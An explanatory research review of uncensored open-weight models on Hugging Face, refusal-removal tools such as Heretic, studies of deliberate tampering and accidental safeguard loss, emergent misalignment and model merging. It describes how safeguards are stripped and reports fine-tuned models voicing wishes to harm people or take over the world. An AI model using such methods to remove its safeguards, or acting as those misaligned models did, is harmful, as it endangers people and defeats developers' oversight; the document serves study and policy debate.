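By early 2026, people had probably published about 4,000 distinct uncensored language models, including merges, and about twice as many repackaged copies. Together, the models and copies made up well under 1% of the hub.

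### Producers and repackagers

10a Labs distinguishes accounts that remove refusals from models (producers) from accounts that repackage the resulting models (redistributors). It found at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors, and 24% of the producers also redistribute. Most producers (61%) published only one uncensored model, while 22 accounts made 31% of all uncensored models, not counting repackaged copies.

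Redistributors convert models into formats such as GGUF, which packs a model into a file that runs on ordinary computers. This work is much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the 8,164 copies: mradermacher (2,905), Triangle104 (936) and RichardErkhov (364). RichardErkhov describes himself as part of "Team mradermacher", so the three accounts may be only two independent operations. Mradermacher takes public requests, with about 3,000 discussions so far, and converts models semi-automatically. Redistributors take whatever is public, and 10a Labs found no sign that they coordinate with producers.

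It is less clear how much these accounts favour uncensored models. 10a Labs says that such models make up 80% of mradermacher's total output and 6% of RichardErkhov's. But it also says that RichardErkhov has more than 26,000 models, so its 364 uncensored models would be less than 1.4% of the total. The percentages may therefore describe only part of each account's output, in which case 80% could be far too high for mradermacher.

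10a Labs reports that people repackage each original an average of 2.4 times (8,164 copies / 3,471 originals), but the number varies a lot. One producer, huihui-ai, published 192 originals, and other accounts made about 1,800 copies of them, or more than nine per original. Excluding huihui-ai, the average falls to 1.9. 10a Labs doesn't report how many originals have no copies, a number that affects whether takedowns work.

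### What automation changed

Removing refusals used to require some knowledge of how language models work internally. In late 2025, the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a free tool that automates the job. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's originals. Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. In that later period, the number of producers grew from roughly 640 to 1,055.

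The tool probably caused most of this increase. Heretic accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, which leaves around 150 a month made in other ways, still well above the 22-month average of 89. Output may already have been growing, so that average would understate the level just before the release. The census also counted only repositories that still existed when 10a Labs collected its data. Older models have had more time to disappear, which would make past output look smaller than it was.

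The share of new uploads based on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Most of these uploads are based on Qwen models. 10a Labs attributes the increase to Qwen's popularity and availability rather than any preference for Chinese models among people who remove refusals.

### Applications built on uncensored models

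10a Labs also searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing software made up 16% each. GPT-5 classified 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, and the rest as ambiguous.

Lin and colleagues got a very different result from a similar search. Two security professionals read the candidates and found 229 applications that used uncensored models. They judged most to have benign purposes and only 14, or 6%, to be designed for malicious services. All 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling. Malicious uses may have grown between the two searches, but the teams also defined malicious use differently. 10a Labs counted an application as malicious if its purpose was hacking, fraud, malware or content "that specifically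 exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could cover much adult fiction. It also had no benign category, so a harmless document tool counted as ambiguous. Only nine repositories in its data were dedicated malware generators.

Most of these projects are small. Together they had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, or seven each on average. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025, and the acceleration began months before Heretic came out. 10a Labs links the acceleration to Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model from its own registry with a single command. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43% of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in 14%. Dolphin, a family of models that is easy to get through Ollama, powers 30% of the applications. Ease of installation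 seems to matter more to application developers than the number of uncensored models.

### Do copies survive when the source is removed?

10a Labs argues that taking down an original model "does not meaningfully reduce availability", because copies remain in other accounts, in other formats and sometimes on other sites. That is plausible, but its only example is weak evidence. Triangle104's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs says that the account's 936 models persist as downstream copies, but it doesn't report checking this. Triangle104 was also a redistributor, so the models that disappeared were themselves copies. Their disappearance immediately removed 11% of the copies in the census from Hugging Face.

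A proper test would track a list of original models and look for a working copy of each one that disappeared. None of the four counts did this, but individual cases mostly support 10a Labs. Copies of Microsoft's WizardLM 2 and VibeVoice stayed available after Microsoft withdrew them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that, under pressure from payment processors, the model-sharing site Civitai banned image models that imitate real people, and users then re-uploaded over 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. That is the largest case, but it involves image models, and 404 Media's figure doesn't show what share of the banned models came back.

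A model disabled on one site can stay available on another, even when nobody disputes that it should be removed. Düzgün's scan found five repositories with malicious files, which people had downloaded 2,428 times. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that Hugging Face disabled the repositories, but one copy was still available on Ollama the next day.

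Lin and colleagues searched five other hosting platforms for the 11,598 uncensored models in their study and found 3,826 of them (33%), mostly on the Chinese sites OpenCSG and ModelScope. They did not find the other two-thirds, though people may have had copies on private machines or under different names.

Removing a popular model from one account almost certainly leaves copies elsewhere, but nobody has shown this for the many obscure models. In Sokhansanj's data, 20 of the 1,303 accounts served 86% of all downloads, and mradermacher alone served 21%. Removing a major redistributor would therefore have a much larger effect than removing a typical producer, at least until somebody uploaded the files again.

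### How Hugging Face applies its policy

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models meant to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese article on Stokel-Walker's findings. Lin and colleagues describe enforcement as reactive, with moderators reviewing models after users report them.

They found a "Not-For-All-Audience" mark on 1,916 of their 11,598 models, or 16.5%, and treated it as a sign that Hugging Face had identified a policy violation. The mark is a doubtful measure of enforcement because uploaders can add it themselves and a marked model is still available to download.

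Outright removals seem to be rare and hard to predict. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a derivative of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, that its uploader had advertised for offensive cyber operations. The uploader, Audnai, still had other models on the site labelled "unrestricted" or "abliterated", including another GLM-5.3 derivative that supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. A different account uploaded a GLM-5.3 derivative and claimed on its page that the model had been successfully tested at producing ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types.

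One possible explanation is that Hugging Face judges a model by its advertised purpose. Removing a model's refusals doesn't in itself make it malicious code, so the policy as described needn't cover every abliterated model. But this doesn't explain why the model with the ransomware claims was still on the site. A rule based on advertising would also be easy to get around, since an uploader could publish the same weights with a blander description.

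### The argument over hosting

Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, says that most demand for these models comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, agrees that they help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities. A defender may need a working example of an attack to test a system, and a model that refuses to write one doesn't help much. Supporters of hosting also don't think open models should copy the restrictions of closed ones, and a person running a model on their own computer may reasonably want to decide what it will answer. Lin and colleagues found 390 models whose descriptions mentioned medical advice or anatomy, and they note that sensitive professional questions are more likely to trigger refusals.

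But the descriptions don't support Weidmann's claim about demand very well. Lin and colleagues found 3,446 models advertised for sexual or other adult role-play, and only 413 for offensive cybersecurity. These counts are based on what uploaders advertise, and someone could use any of the models for research. Still, the most visible specialised use is adult entertainment, which doesn't fit the picture of either a research community or a cybercrime market.

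Critics worry more about the worst users than about typical ones. George Kurtz, head of the security company CrowdStrike, argues that open-weight models are now nearly as capable as the best closed ones, and that anyone can have that capability without guardrails. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums, some with instructions for building a private substitute for commercial crime tools. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the possible benefits don't outweigh the risks, especially as nobody can control a model after its release. Stokel-Walker adds that how Hugging Face follows its own policy has become a more pressing question since Nvidia bought the site.

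Much of the disagreement is about what removing a model would achieve. If copies always survive, removal inconveniences researchers and does little to stop criminals. The case for removal is stronger if most obscure models would disappear or become too much trouble for a casual misuser to find. The evidence on persistence is inconclusive, and the answer probably differs between huihui-ai's most copied models and a fine-tune that 12 people have downloaded.

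There are options between hosting everything and removing it. Andrew Arditi, an AI researcher, wants more work on ways to customise models without stripping out nearly all of their safeguards. Hugging Face already lets uploaders require users to accept conditions or share contact details before downloading a model. Meeting these requirements would take a security researcher a few minutes and might put off some casual misusers. But Sokhansanj points out that third parties who re-host a model don't necessarily keep the original's login requirement, so requirements on the original would do little unless Hugging Face also applied them to the copies.

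## What happens to safeguards when a model is modified?

Some people deliberately try to remove a model's safeguards, and others weaken them by accident while training the model for something else. Accidental weakening mainly matters to organisations that believe their model is still safe, such as a clinic that has fine-tuned a chatbot on its own notes. Deliberate attempts show how well the original model's refusals resist removal.

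### Accidental losses

In 2023, Meta released Llama 2 and OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) warned in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that safeguards at the time addressed what users typed but not what they could do by training a model. They found that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets could weaken refusals, though less than harmful examples did.

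Later experiments found that harmless fine-tuning can also push a model the other way. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini to generate 1,000 harmless questions and answers, checked that none touched on safety, and translated them into eight languages, including Hindi, Portuguese and Irish. They fine-tuned six post-trained models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on each version of the data using three random seeds. They then tested 357 models, including the six originals, on SORRY-Bench's 440 harmful requests, both in English and in the fine-tuning language.

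The table shows the percentage of English requests that the smallest model in each family complied with, before and after fine-tuning in three of the languages.

| Model | Original release | Fine-tuned in English | Fine-tuned in Portuguese | Fine-tuned in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.2 | 65.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.5 | 38.4 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.2 | 69.8 | 72.5 | 36.5 |

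The training content was the same in every column, yet Gemma's compliance more than doubled and Qwen's fell. Gentler training changed Gemma's compliance less, to between 37% and 45%. Training probably damaged Qwen rather than improving its judgement, because the model also became less likely to answer harmless requests. When Hawkins and colleagues trained models for five passes through the data, compliance often dropped to zero, apparently because the models had stopped working properly. On the safeguard score alone, these models would have looked like the safest in the study.

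The language of the test also mattered. After fine-tuning in Portuguese, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. After fine-tuning in languages other than English, it generally complied with fewer harmful requests in English. A company that fine-tuned this model for Brazilian customers and ran only the standard English test could conclude that it had become safer.

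Some of that fourfold rise may come from better Portuguese rather than weaker refusals. The original models generally complied less often in other languages than in English, possibly because they understood the requests less well. The judge also read machine translations of the replies. Reviewers found 94% of the sampled Portuguese translations accurate, but only 74% of those from Irish and Tagalog, so the results for those two languages are less reliable.

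Capability scores were poor predictors of which models had lost safeguards. The smaller Llama and Gemma models both complied with more harmful requests, but Llama's score on a general knowledge test fell while Gemma's rose. A team that checks whether its fine-tuned model still answers ordinary questions correctly therefore learns almost nothing about whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

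### Drift in fine-tunes that people have published

Researchers who make their own fine-tunes usually apply one recipe to every model, while people on Hugging Face use many recipes and often don't document them. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared public models with the original releases on 15 benchmarks covering harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, refusals of harmless requests, and general knowledge and reasoning. Eight of the models were related to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and four descended from Qwen3-1.7B.

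The eight Llama models averaged 4.9 points lower than the original for safety on harmful requests, on a scale of 0 to 100. However, one of the eight is the pretrained base, which never had refusals to lose, and another is an abliterated model. Without these two, the average loss is about 3.3 points. Most of that comes from one fine-tune that lost 14.2 points, while another of the six gained 6.2.

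The four Qwen models showed no average loss on harmful requests, but their average score for answering harmless ones fell by 20.1 points. One fine-tune, made for calling software functions, gained 18.5 points on harmful requests and lost 29.7 on harmless ones, so it seems to have started refusing more requests of both kinds. This counts as negative safeguard drift, but the model is less useful and probably no better at telling them apart.

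These averages are rough because the judges often disagreed. Han and Takahashi had three language models label each response and used the majority label. In one set of about 276,000 responses, all three models gave the same label only 22.4% of the time, while choosing between the two possible labels at random would have produced agreement 25% of the time. Agreement was better on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended ones. The abliterated Llama model's result is also puzzling, since it lost only 1.9 points on harmful requests. Either removing its refusals hardly worked or the scoring missed most of the effect.

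The 276,000 responses came from models that the two researchers had tried to repair. Their paper's main proposal is a small patch that is made once from an original release and can then be added to any of its fine-tunes to strengthen refusals. By the judges' majority vote, the patch raised the Llama models' average score on harmful requests by 8.5 points, which more than made up for the loss. But the improvement vanished when the researchers used only one judge, for two of the judges. The patch also made the models slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. It may be possible to repair an accidental loss without retraining, but these results are weak evidence that the patch does so.

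Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models, so their sample isn't representative of the hub, but it suggests that typical accidental losses are modest and vary a lot between fine-tunes. An organisation choosing a fine-tune therefore needs a test of that particular model, because its losses could be far from the average for its family.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to innocent questions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. Its answers on unrelated topics then included statements that it wanted to harm people or take over the world, although the training data contained nothing like this. They called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended.

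The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of about 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The stated purpose of the code also mattered. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which the training data presented the same flawed code as teaching material, and most of the effect disappeared. This suggests that the model was responding more to apparent bad intent than to the code itself. In a later study of open-weight models by Dickson, though, the teaching version still caused more misalignment than in the original.

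Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest replication. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models on either insecure or secure code, then gave them 240 unfinished sentences to complete, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship after training on secure code, but about tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code. Another language model rated each completion from 0 to 10 for alignment. Any fine-tuning can lower this score somewhat, so the comparison with secure code is needed to measure what the insecure code added.

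GPT-4o showed the effect again. Only two of the open-weight models showed it in both of their training runs. After training on insecure code, DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 3.1 and 4.4 points lower, and Qwen3-235B scored 1.0 and 1.2 points lower. Three other open-weight models showed the effect in one run, and seven, with up to 120 billion parameters, never did. Scores tended to drop more in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67, but that figure depends on a handful of very large models, and the size of GPT-4o is an outside estimate.

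Dickson found misalignment rates well under 1% in models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. That fits the idea that insecure code mainly affects very large models, but other training data can affect smaller ones. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by Chua and colleagues in which training on harmful medical data made Qwen3-32B give misaligned answers about 42% of the time, while insecure code had no effect on it. Kaplan also found a large change in a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on harmful medical advice, as long as the model answered without reasoning first. A model's size is therefore not enough reason to consider it immune.

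Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment is avoidable because it appears late in training. They saved copies of the models throughout training and looked for the last copy with no statistically significant misalignment. On average, these copies had learned 93% of the task, and in five of the seven affected runs they had learned at least 90%. In one Qwen3-235B run, the copy had learned only 75%. On medical data, stopping early avoided the related problem of untruthful answers in 67% of cases.

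This is useful advice for a careful company, but a difference can be real without being statistically significant, so some of the "safe" copies may have been slightly misaligned. The method also requires someone to test for misalignment during training. A person fine-tuning a model at home might check only whether it has learned the task, and by that measure the later copies look better. Changing the pretraining data may not prevent the problem either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites work by Tice and colleagues in which models trained on four versions of a pretraining dataset all became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including those that had started out least misaligned.

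### Deliberate removal

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI, is the broadest recent test of deliberate tampering. The researchers modified 21 open-weight models in nine ways. Two were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, to represent accidents. Six trained the models on harmful material, and one interfered with a model's internal calculations while it was running.

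They used StrongREJECT to score answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. They also gave the models 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For each model and type of tampering, they tried up to 40 versions. They reported the most harmful version that kept at least 90% of the original model's MMLU-Pro score, a choice that someone planning misuse could also make.

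All 21 models could reach a harmfulness score above 0.74. Among those with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no added defences, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Average scores across the models ranged from 0.76 to 0.84 for the six kinds of harmful training, so the choice among them made only a modest difference. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the score averaged 0.85 after harmful tampering and 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning. The score for harmless fine-tuning is high partly because it is also the worst result from a search, and an ordinary user wouldn't be trying to find the worst result.

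Without the limit on lost ability, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B from one type of training scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. It complied readily but would have been of little use to a criminal. A model that starts at 45% can lose 4.5 points and stay within the limit, but the standard error of a score on 560 questions is about 2.1 points, so some of the reported versions may have lost slightly more than a tenth of their ability. StrongREJECT also doesn't check whether harmful instructions would work, so a fluent wrong answer can score highly.

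Safety training before release had no consistent effect on how models behaved after harmful tampering. After tampering, Qwen3-4B was less harmful than its pretrained base, with an average score of 0.76 compared with 0.84. It refused slightly more often and gave less detailed answers when it complied. In the Llama 3 family, the post-trained models were usually more harmful than their bases. At 8 billion parameters, the two refused equally often, but the post-trained model wrote better answers. Training a model to follow instructions well can apparently make it more useful to someone misusing it once its refusals are gone.

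Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. Only one, TAR, clearly refused more than the undefended model after harmful tampering, declining 38% of requests compared with 10%. But TAR was less capable even before tampering, scoring 18% on MMLU-Pro compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues then built their own versions of seven defences and applied them to three models. None of these defences held up against the full range of tampering.

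Some of these defences did work against a much weaker attack. One, Booster, cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. It might therefore stop someone who makes one weak attempt, but not someone who keeps trying. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* adds that safeguards built to resist harmful training can still fail against tampering that takes fewer resources and involves no training.

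The University of Waterloo's announcement, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, misleadingly describes the 21 models tested as some of the most popular open-weight models. All 21 have 8 billion parameters or fewer and come from three families, several are pretrained bases, and five are defended versions of a single Llama model. In the announcement, Sirisha Rambhatla, a Waterloo professor on the team, says that open-weight models "remain essential to AI research and accountability". Her colleague Saad Hossain says that current defences don't seem strong enough to guarantee that a public model stays safe no matter who modifies it. The results support Hossain's point, at least for refusals. The group did not test models whose developers had left dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

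### Uncensored models that anyone can download

Hossain and colleagues measured what skilled researchers could do, but most people who want an uncensored model will download one. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 such models on 50 unsafe prompts, covering subjects such as fraud, election disinformation and illegal instructions. They complied, fully or in part, with an average of 80.0% of the prompts, compared with 19.2% for five models that had not been uncensored.

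That gap of about 61 points is an imperfect measure of safeguard drift, because most of the 20 models weren't compared with their own parents. One of the five comparison models, DeepSeek's distilled version of a Qwen model, complied 39% of the time, far more often than the others. Its further training may have weakened its safeguards as a side effect. Still, the gap is too wide to be explained by the choice of comparison models. GPT-5 labelled the responses, and its decisions about whether a model had complied matched the author's on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

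The modified models' compliance increased least for prompts asking for biased content, perhaps because people who remove refusals don't make bias a priority. For a group of harmful instructions that included fraud and phishing, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%. Only 2.6% of the modified models' responses were nonsense and another 0.6% were errors, so the garbled replies that confuse some safety tests were rare. The study didn't check whether the coherent replies were correct.

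The label "uncensored" is therefore often accurate but not always, as the abliterated 1-billion-parameter Llama model suggests. The sample of 20 models also favoured large and recent models from each family, while many of the repositories in the censuses hold smaller or older ones. Using the 80% average to estimate how an obscure uncensored model behaves therefore leaves a wide margin of error.

### Do results from small models carry over?

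Most of this evidence comes from models that fit on one good graphics card, while the largest open releases now have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. The studies have conflicting results about what happens for larger models.

In the multilingual study, accidental changes to safeguards were generally smaller in the 3- and 4-billion-parameter models than in the tiny ones. In a smaller check using gentle training, Llama with 8 billion parameters complied more after fine-tuning, and Qwen with 8 and 14 billion complied less, the same directions as in the smallest Llama and Qwen models. Han and Takahashi also tested four derivatives of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose average score on harmful requests rose by 1.4 points, and four of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose average fell by 2.3. Both groups included models advertised as uncensored or similar, so the small average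 changes are again a poor guide to individual models. Neither study tested refusals in models with more than 27 billion parameters, and it would be risky to assume that the changes keep shrinking.

Deliberately removing safeguards seems to work about as well on larger models. After one kind of harmful training, Llama 3 70B Instruct reached a harmfulness score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for its smaller counterpart. This preliminary test included only two large models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* also found no consistent link between size and compliance among the public models, with some 14-billion-parameter models matching or exceeding 70-billion-parameter ones.

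Very small models can look more resistant to tampering than they are. After harmful tampering, the pretrained base of Qwen3-0.6B had an average harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the Qwen3-8B base. The two refused almost equally often, and the smaller model scored lower mainly because its answers were vaguer and less convincing. When two models comply at the same rate, the larger one is likely to be more dangerous because its answers are better.

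Emergent misalignment from insecure code appears most reliably in the largest models, while accidental loss of refusals shows the opposite trend. No single correction for size would work for these two problems and deliberate removal of refusals. A developer releasing a trillion-parameter model can reasonably expect that someone will be able to remove its refusals, but has little evidence about how ordinary fine-tuning will affect them.

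### Merging and the "safety floor"

Merging can weaken safeguards even when it is done for a good reason. Post-training tends to make models overconfident, so they assign near-certainty to answers that are often wrong. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tried to fix this by blending post-trained models with their own pretrained bases. In the merging formula given earlier, this corresponds to a single fine-tune whose λ runs from 0 (the base) to 1 (the post-trained model). Their main method followed a curved path between the two sets of weights, but a straight path gave similar results.

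The merges were often better calibrated than the post-trained model and more accurate than either parent. On MMLU-Pro, the post-trained 27-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 47.8%, its base 49.4%, and a merge halfway between them 51.9%. A hobbyist looking for a more accurate model would have good reason to upload that merge.

Hu and colleagues tested the safety of nine merges each of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used ToxiGen to measure how well a model avoids toxic content (higher is safer) and WMDP to measure knowledge that could help with weapons or cyberattacks (higher is more hazardous). The table shows four points along each path.

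| Model | Gemma: ToxiGen | Gemma: WMDP | Qwen: ToxiGen | Qwen: WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained base | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| Halfway merge | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| Merge nearest the post-trained model | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| Post-trained model | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Hazardous knowledge barely changed, as expected if pretraining supplies most of it. The toxicity safeguard weakened faster than the mix changed. Even the merge closest to Gemma's post-trained model lost about two-thirds of the improvement from post-training, and the equivalent Qwen merge lost all of it. Neither benchmark tests whether a model would refuse a dangerous request, so these results don't show how fast refusals disappear.

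Hu and colleagues argue that merging a pretrained base model with its post-trained version creates no new risk when the base is already public. Anyone who wants a model without safety training can download the base, which they call the "safety floor", and they say the merged model is at least as safe as the base alone.

Their own results don't quite fit that claim. All nine Qwen merges scored below the base on the toxicity test, by up to 2.5 points. On hazardous knowledge, 15 of the 18 merges scored higher than both parents, by up to 2.4 points. These differences are small and could partly be noise. But merging raised accuracy on ordinary tests, so it could plausibly have slightly raised accuracy on hazardous subjects too.

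A larger problem is that a pretrained base is hard to use. Before any tampering, Mistral 7B's base scored 0.31 for harmfulness in TamperBench, while the post-trained version scored 0.64. The researchers found many of the base's replies incoherent when they read a sample, and they attributed its lower score to difficulty following instructions, so the base wasn't safer in any useful sense. A merge can lose much of the post-trained model's safeguards while keeping its ability to follow instructions. In the Gemma experiment, the 12-billion-parameter base met 19% of the demands in an instruction-following test. The merge nearest the post-trained model had lost most of its toxicity safeguard but still met 76%, almost the same as the post-trained model's 77%.

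Some invented numbers show why this breaks the argument. Suppose a base complies with 95% of dangerous requests but gives a usable answer in only 10% of those cases. The post-trained model complies with 5%, and 80% of its answers are usable. A merge complies with 50%, and 75% of its answers are usable. The shares of dangerous requests that get usable help are then:

- base: 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5%
- post-trained model: 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%
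- merge: 0.50 × 0.75 = 37.5%

The merged model complies less often than the base model, so it is safer if safety means refusing. But it still gives about four times as much usable help as the base model.

The argument also applies only to merges between a model and its own base. People on the hub combine models from many sources, and a merge that includes a chemistry or hacking fine-tune may have skills the base never had. It may also be more likely to comply with requests that call for those skills. The most compliant of the 20 models tested in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* was a merge that included another tested model, and it refused less often than that parent. This is a single case, and the merge's other components or later training could explain the difference.

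Some developers publish only the post-trained model. The first person to remove the refusals from such a model makes something new available, because the public had no base model to use instead. Withholding the base probably doesn't protect a model for long, though, since Hossain and colleagues could remove the refusals from every post-trained model they tried. It might delay misuse by people who would download a model with its refusals already removed but wouldn't know how to remove them themselves.

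Convenience matters even when a base model is public. A specialist could already turn the base into an uncensored assistant, but a merge that works as a chatbot, in a format that runs on an ordinary computer, gives the same help to people who have never trained a model. Defenders of the floor argument can reply that thousands of uncensored chatbots are already available, so one more makes little difference. That is often true for older and weaker models, but it is less convincing in the first days after a major release, before anyone has uploaded an uncensored version.

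The argument is easier to defend if it compares a new derivative with all the models already public, not just with its base. The derivative adds little risk if people can already get a model that is as capable, as compliant and as easy to use. A pretrained base is usually harder to use, but an existing uncensored copy of the same release may match the derivative in all three respects. Where such a copy exists, whether the derivative adds risk depends largely on how much capability its makers have added.

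## How much capability can fine-tuning and merging add?

How much capability a derivative can gain depends on where the gain comes from. Further training can draw out ability that the original weights already support but the released model seldom shows. This takes little training, but it can't go beyond what those weights support. Further training can also add knowledge or skill that the weights lack, which takes data or practice in the missing subject. It can also copy a stronger model's answers (distillation), which takes access to that model.

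One training run often does several of these at once, so it is rarely clear from a higher score which of them caused it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, separated hidden ability from missing knowledge while studying safeguards against biological weapons. They removed documents on hazardous biology from some language models' pretraining data, so those models never learned the subject. For other models, they left the documents in and later applied circuit breaking, a training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen topic. They then fine-tuned both kinds on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. The circuit-broken models soon recovered their knowledge of the subject, while the models trained on filtered data showed no improvement.

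Training on unrelated text can therefore restore an ability, as long as the model learned it in pretraining. The *Deep Ignorance* paper quotes a stronger claim, made by Jain and colleagues in 2023, that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" over them. If that were always true, a careful enough test of the original release would reveal nearly everything its derivatives could do.

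### A thousand examples

The best-known case of drawing out ability is *s1*, a paper from early 2025 by Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues. They selected 1,000 difficult questions, mostly in maths, and collected written reasoning for each from one of Google's Gemini models. They then fine-tuned a post-trained Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on this data, which took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 27% to 50%, and its score on a 500-question maths test rose from 84% to 93%. The AIME gain is only seven more correct answers out of 30, but the gain on the larger test is too big to be noise.

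The model more likely learned to reason at length before answering than learned new mathematics, because a thousand worked answers can't contain much that a model of that size hasn't already seen. More data hardly helped. Training on all 59,000 examples the team had gathered gave 53% on the AIME, while training on a random thousand gave 37%, so the choice of examples mattered more than their number.

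A student with a modest budget can achieve this kind of gain, but only once per model. Developers now train most new releases to reason at length, so fine-tuning one of them uncovers less hidden ability.

### Copying a stronger model

Since Gemini wrote the reasoning, s1 was also a case of distillation. Another is OpenThinker, one of the public fine-tunes that Hochlehnert and colleagues retested. It is a Qwen model trained on reasoning written by R1, a much larger model from DeepSeek. OpenThinker's gain held up on a later exam, unlike those of LIMR and Oat-Zero, which used reinforcement learning. Those two started from a different Qwen model that already specialised in maths, so the comparison isn't a fair one. Still, training on a stronger model's reasoning seems to be one of the more dependable ways for a small team to improve a small model.

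OpenThinker came from a collaboration that included university researchers, and there are few good measurements of what hobbyists get from distillation. Many uploaders say they trained a model on a frontier system's answers, but that doesn't show how capable the model became, because a student model can pick up its teacher's style without its accuracy.

A distilled model isn't strictly limited by its teacher's ability either. The security blog post *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes a private test built from vulnerabilities that the blog's researchers had found themselves, including one that allowed account takeovers at a major American bank. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from Zhipu, beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at finding and exploiting them. If Zhipu did train GLM-5.1 on Claude's answers, copying alone can't explain why it did better than Claude. But the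 test had only ten scenarios, and GLM-5.1 is a company's product, not a community modification.

### Combining skills by merging

Merging can produce a large gain when each parent has something that the others lack. In 2024, Akiba, Shing and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI combined a Japanese language model with two English maths models, all with 7 billion parameters. Choosing the mixing proportions by hand is guesswork, so they used an evolutionary search, in which a program tried many sets of proportions, scored each merge on practice problems, and generated new sets from the best ones. On 250 maths problems in Japanese, the three parents scored 10%, 18% and 30%, and the best merge of their weights scored 52%.

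Nobody trained the merge on Japanese maths. However, the test counted an answer as correct only if the reasoning was in Japanese, so the maths models probably lost marks for using English. Some of the gain therefore came from applying existing maths skill in Japanese. That was useful to Japanese speakers, but it doesn't mean that the merge could solve problems that none of its parent models could solve.

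Merging usually adds less capability than fine-tuning, as the small gains in the T5 and Gemma experiments suggest. It can't add facts that none of the parent models has. Its main advantage is that it takes little computing power, because the search for a good merge only requires running and scoring the candidates.

### What public fine-tunes have gained

Experiments like these show what researchers can do on purpose. Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (*Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, 2026) tested 2,026 public models from four families to see what people have uploaded. For each family, they picked the 300 most popular fine-tunes and 100 random ones, did the same for adapters where they could, and dropped the many models that failed to download or run. They tested the rest on 2,500 questions, divided evenly among school science, common sense, general knowledge, Python coding and grade-school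 maths.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The "popular release" is the highest-scoring of a family's widely used official versions. The best model in maths isn't necessarily the best overall.

| Family | Models tested | Random model, overall | Popular release, overall | Best model, overall | Maths, popular release → best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 479 | 58.8 | 71.6 | 73.2 | 83.5 → 89.0 |
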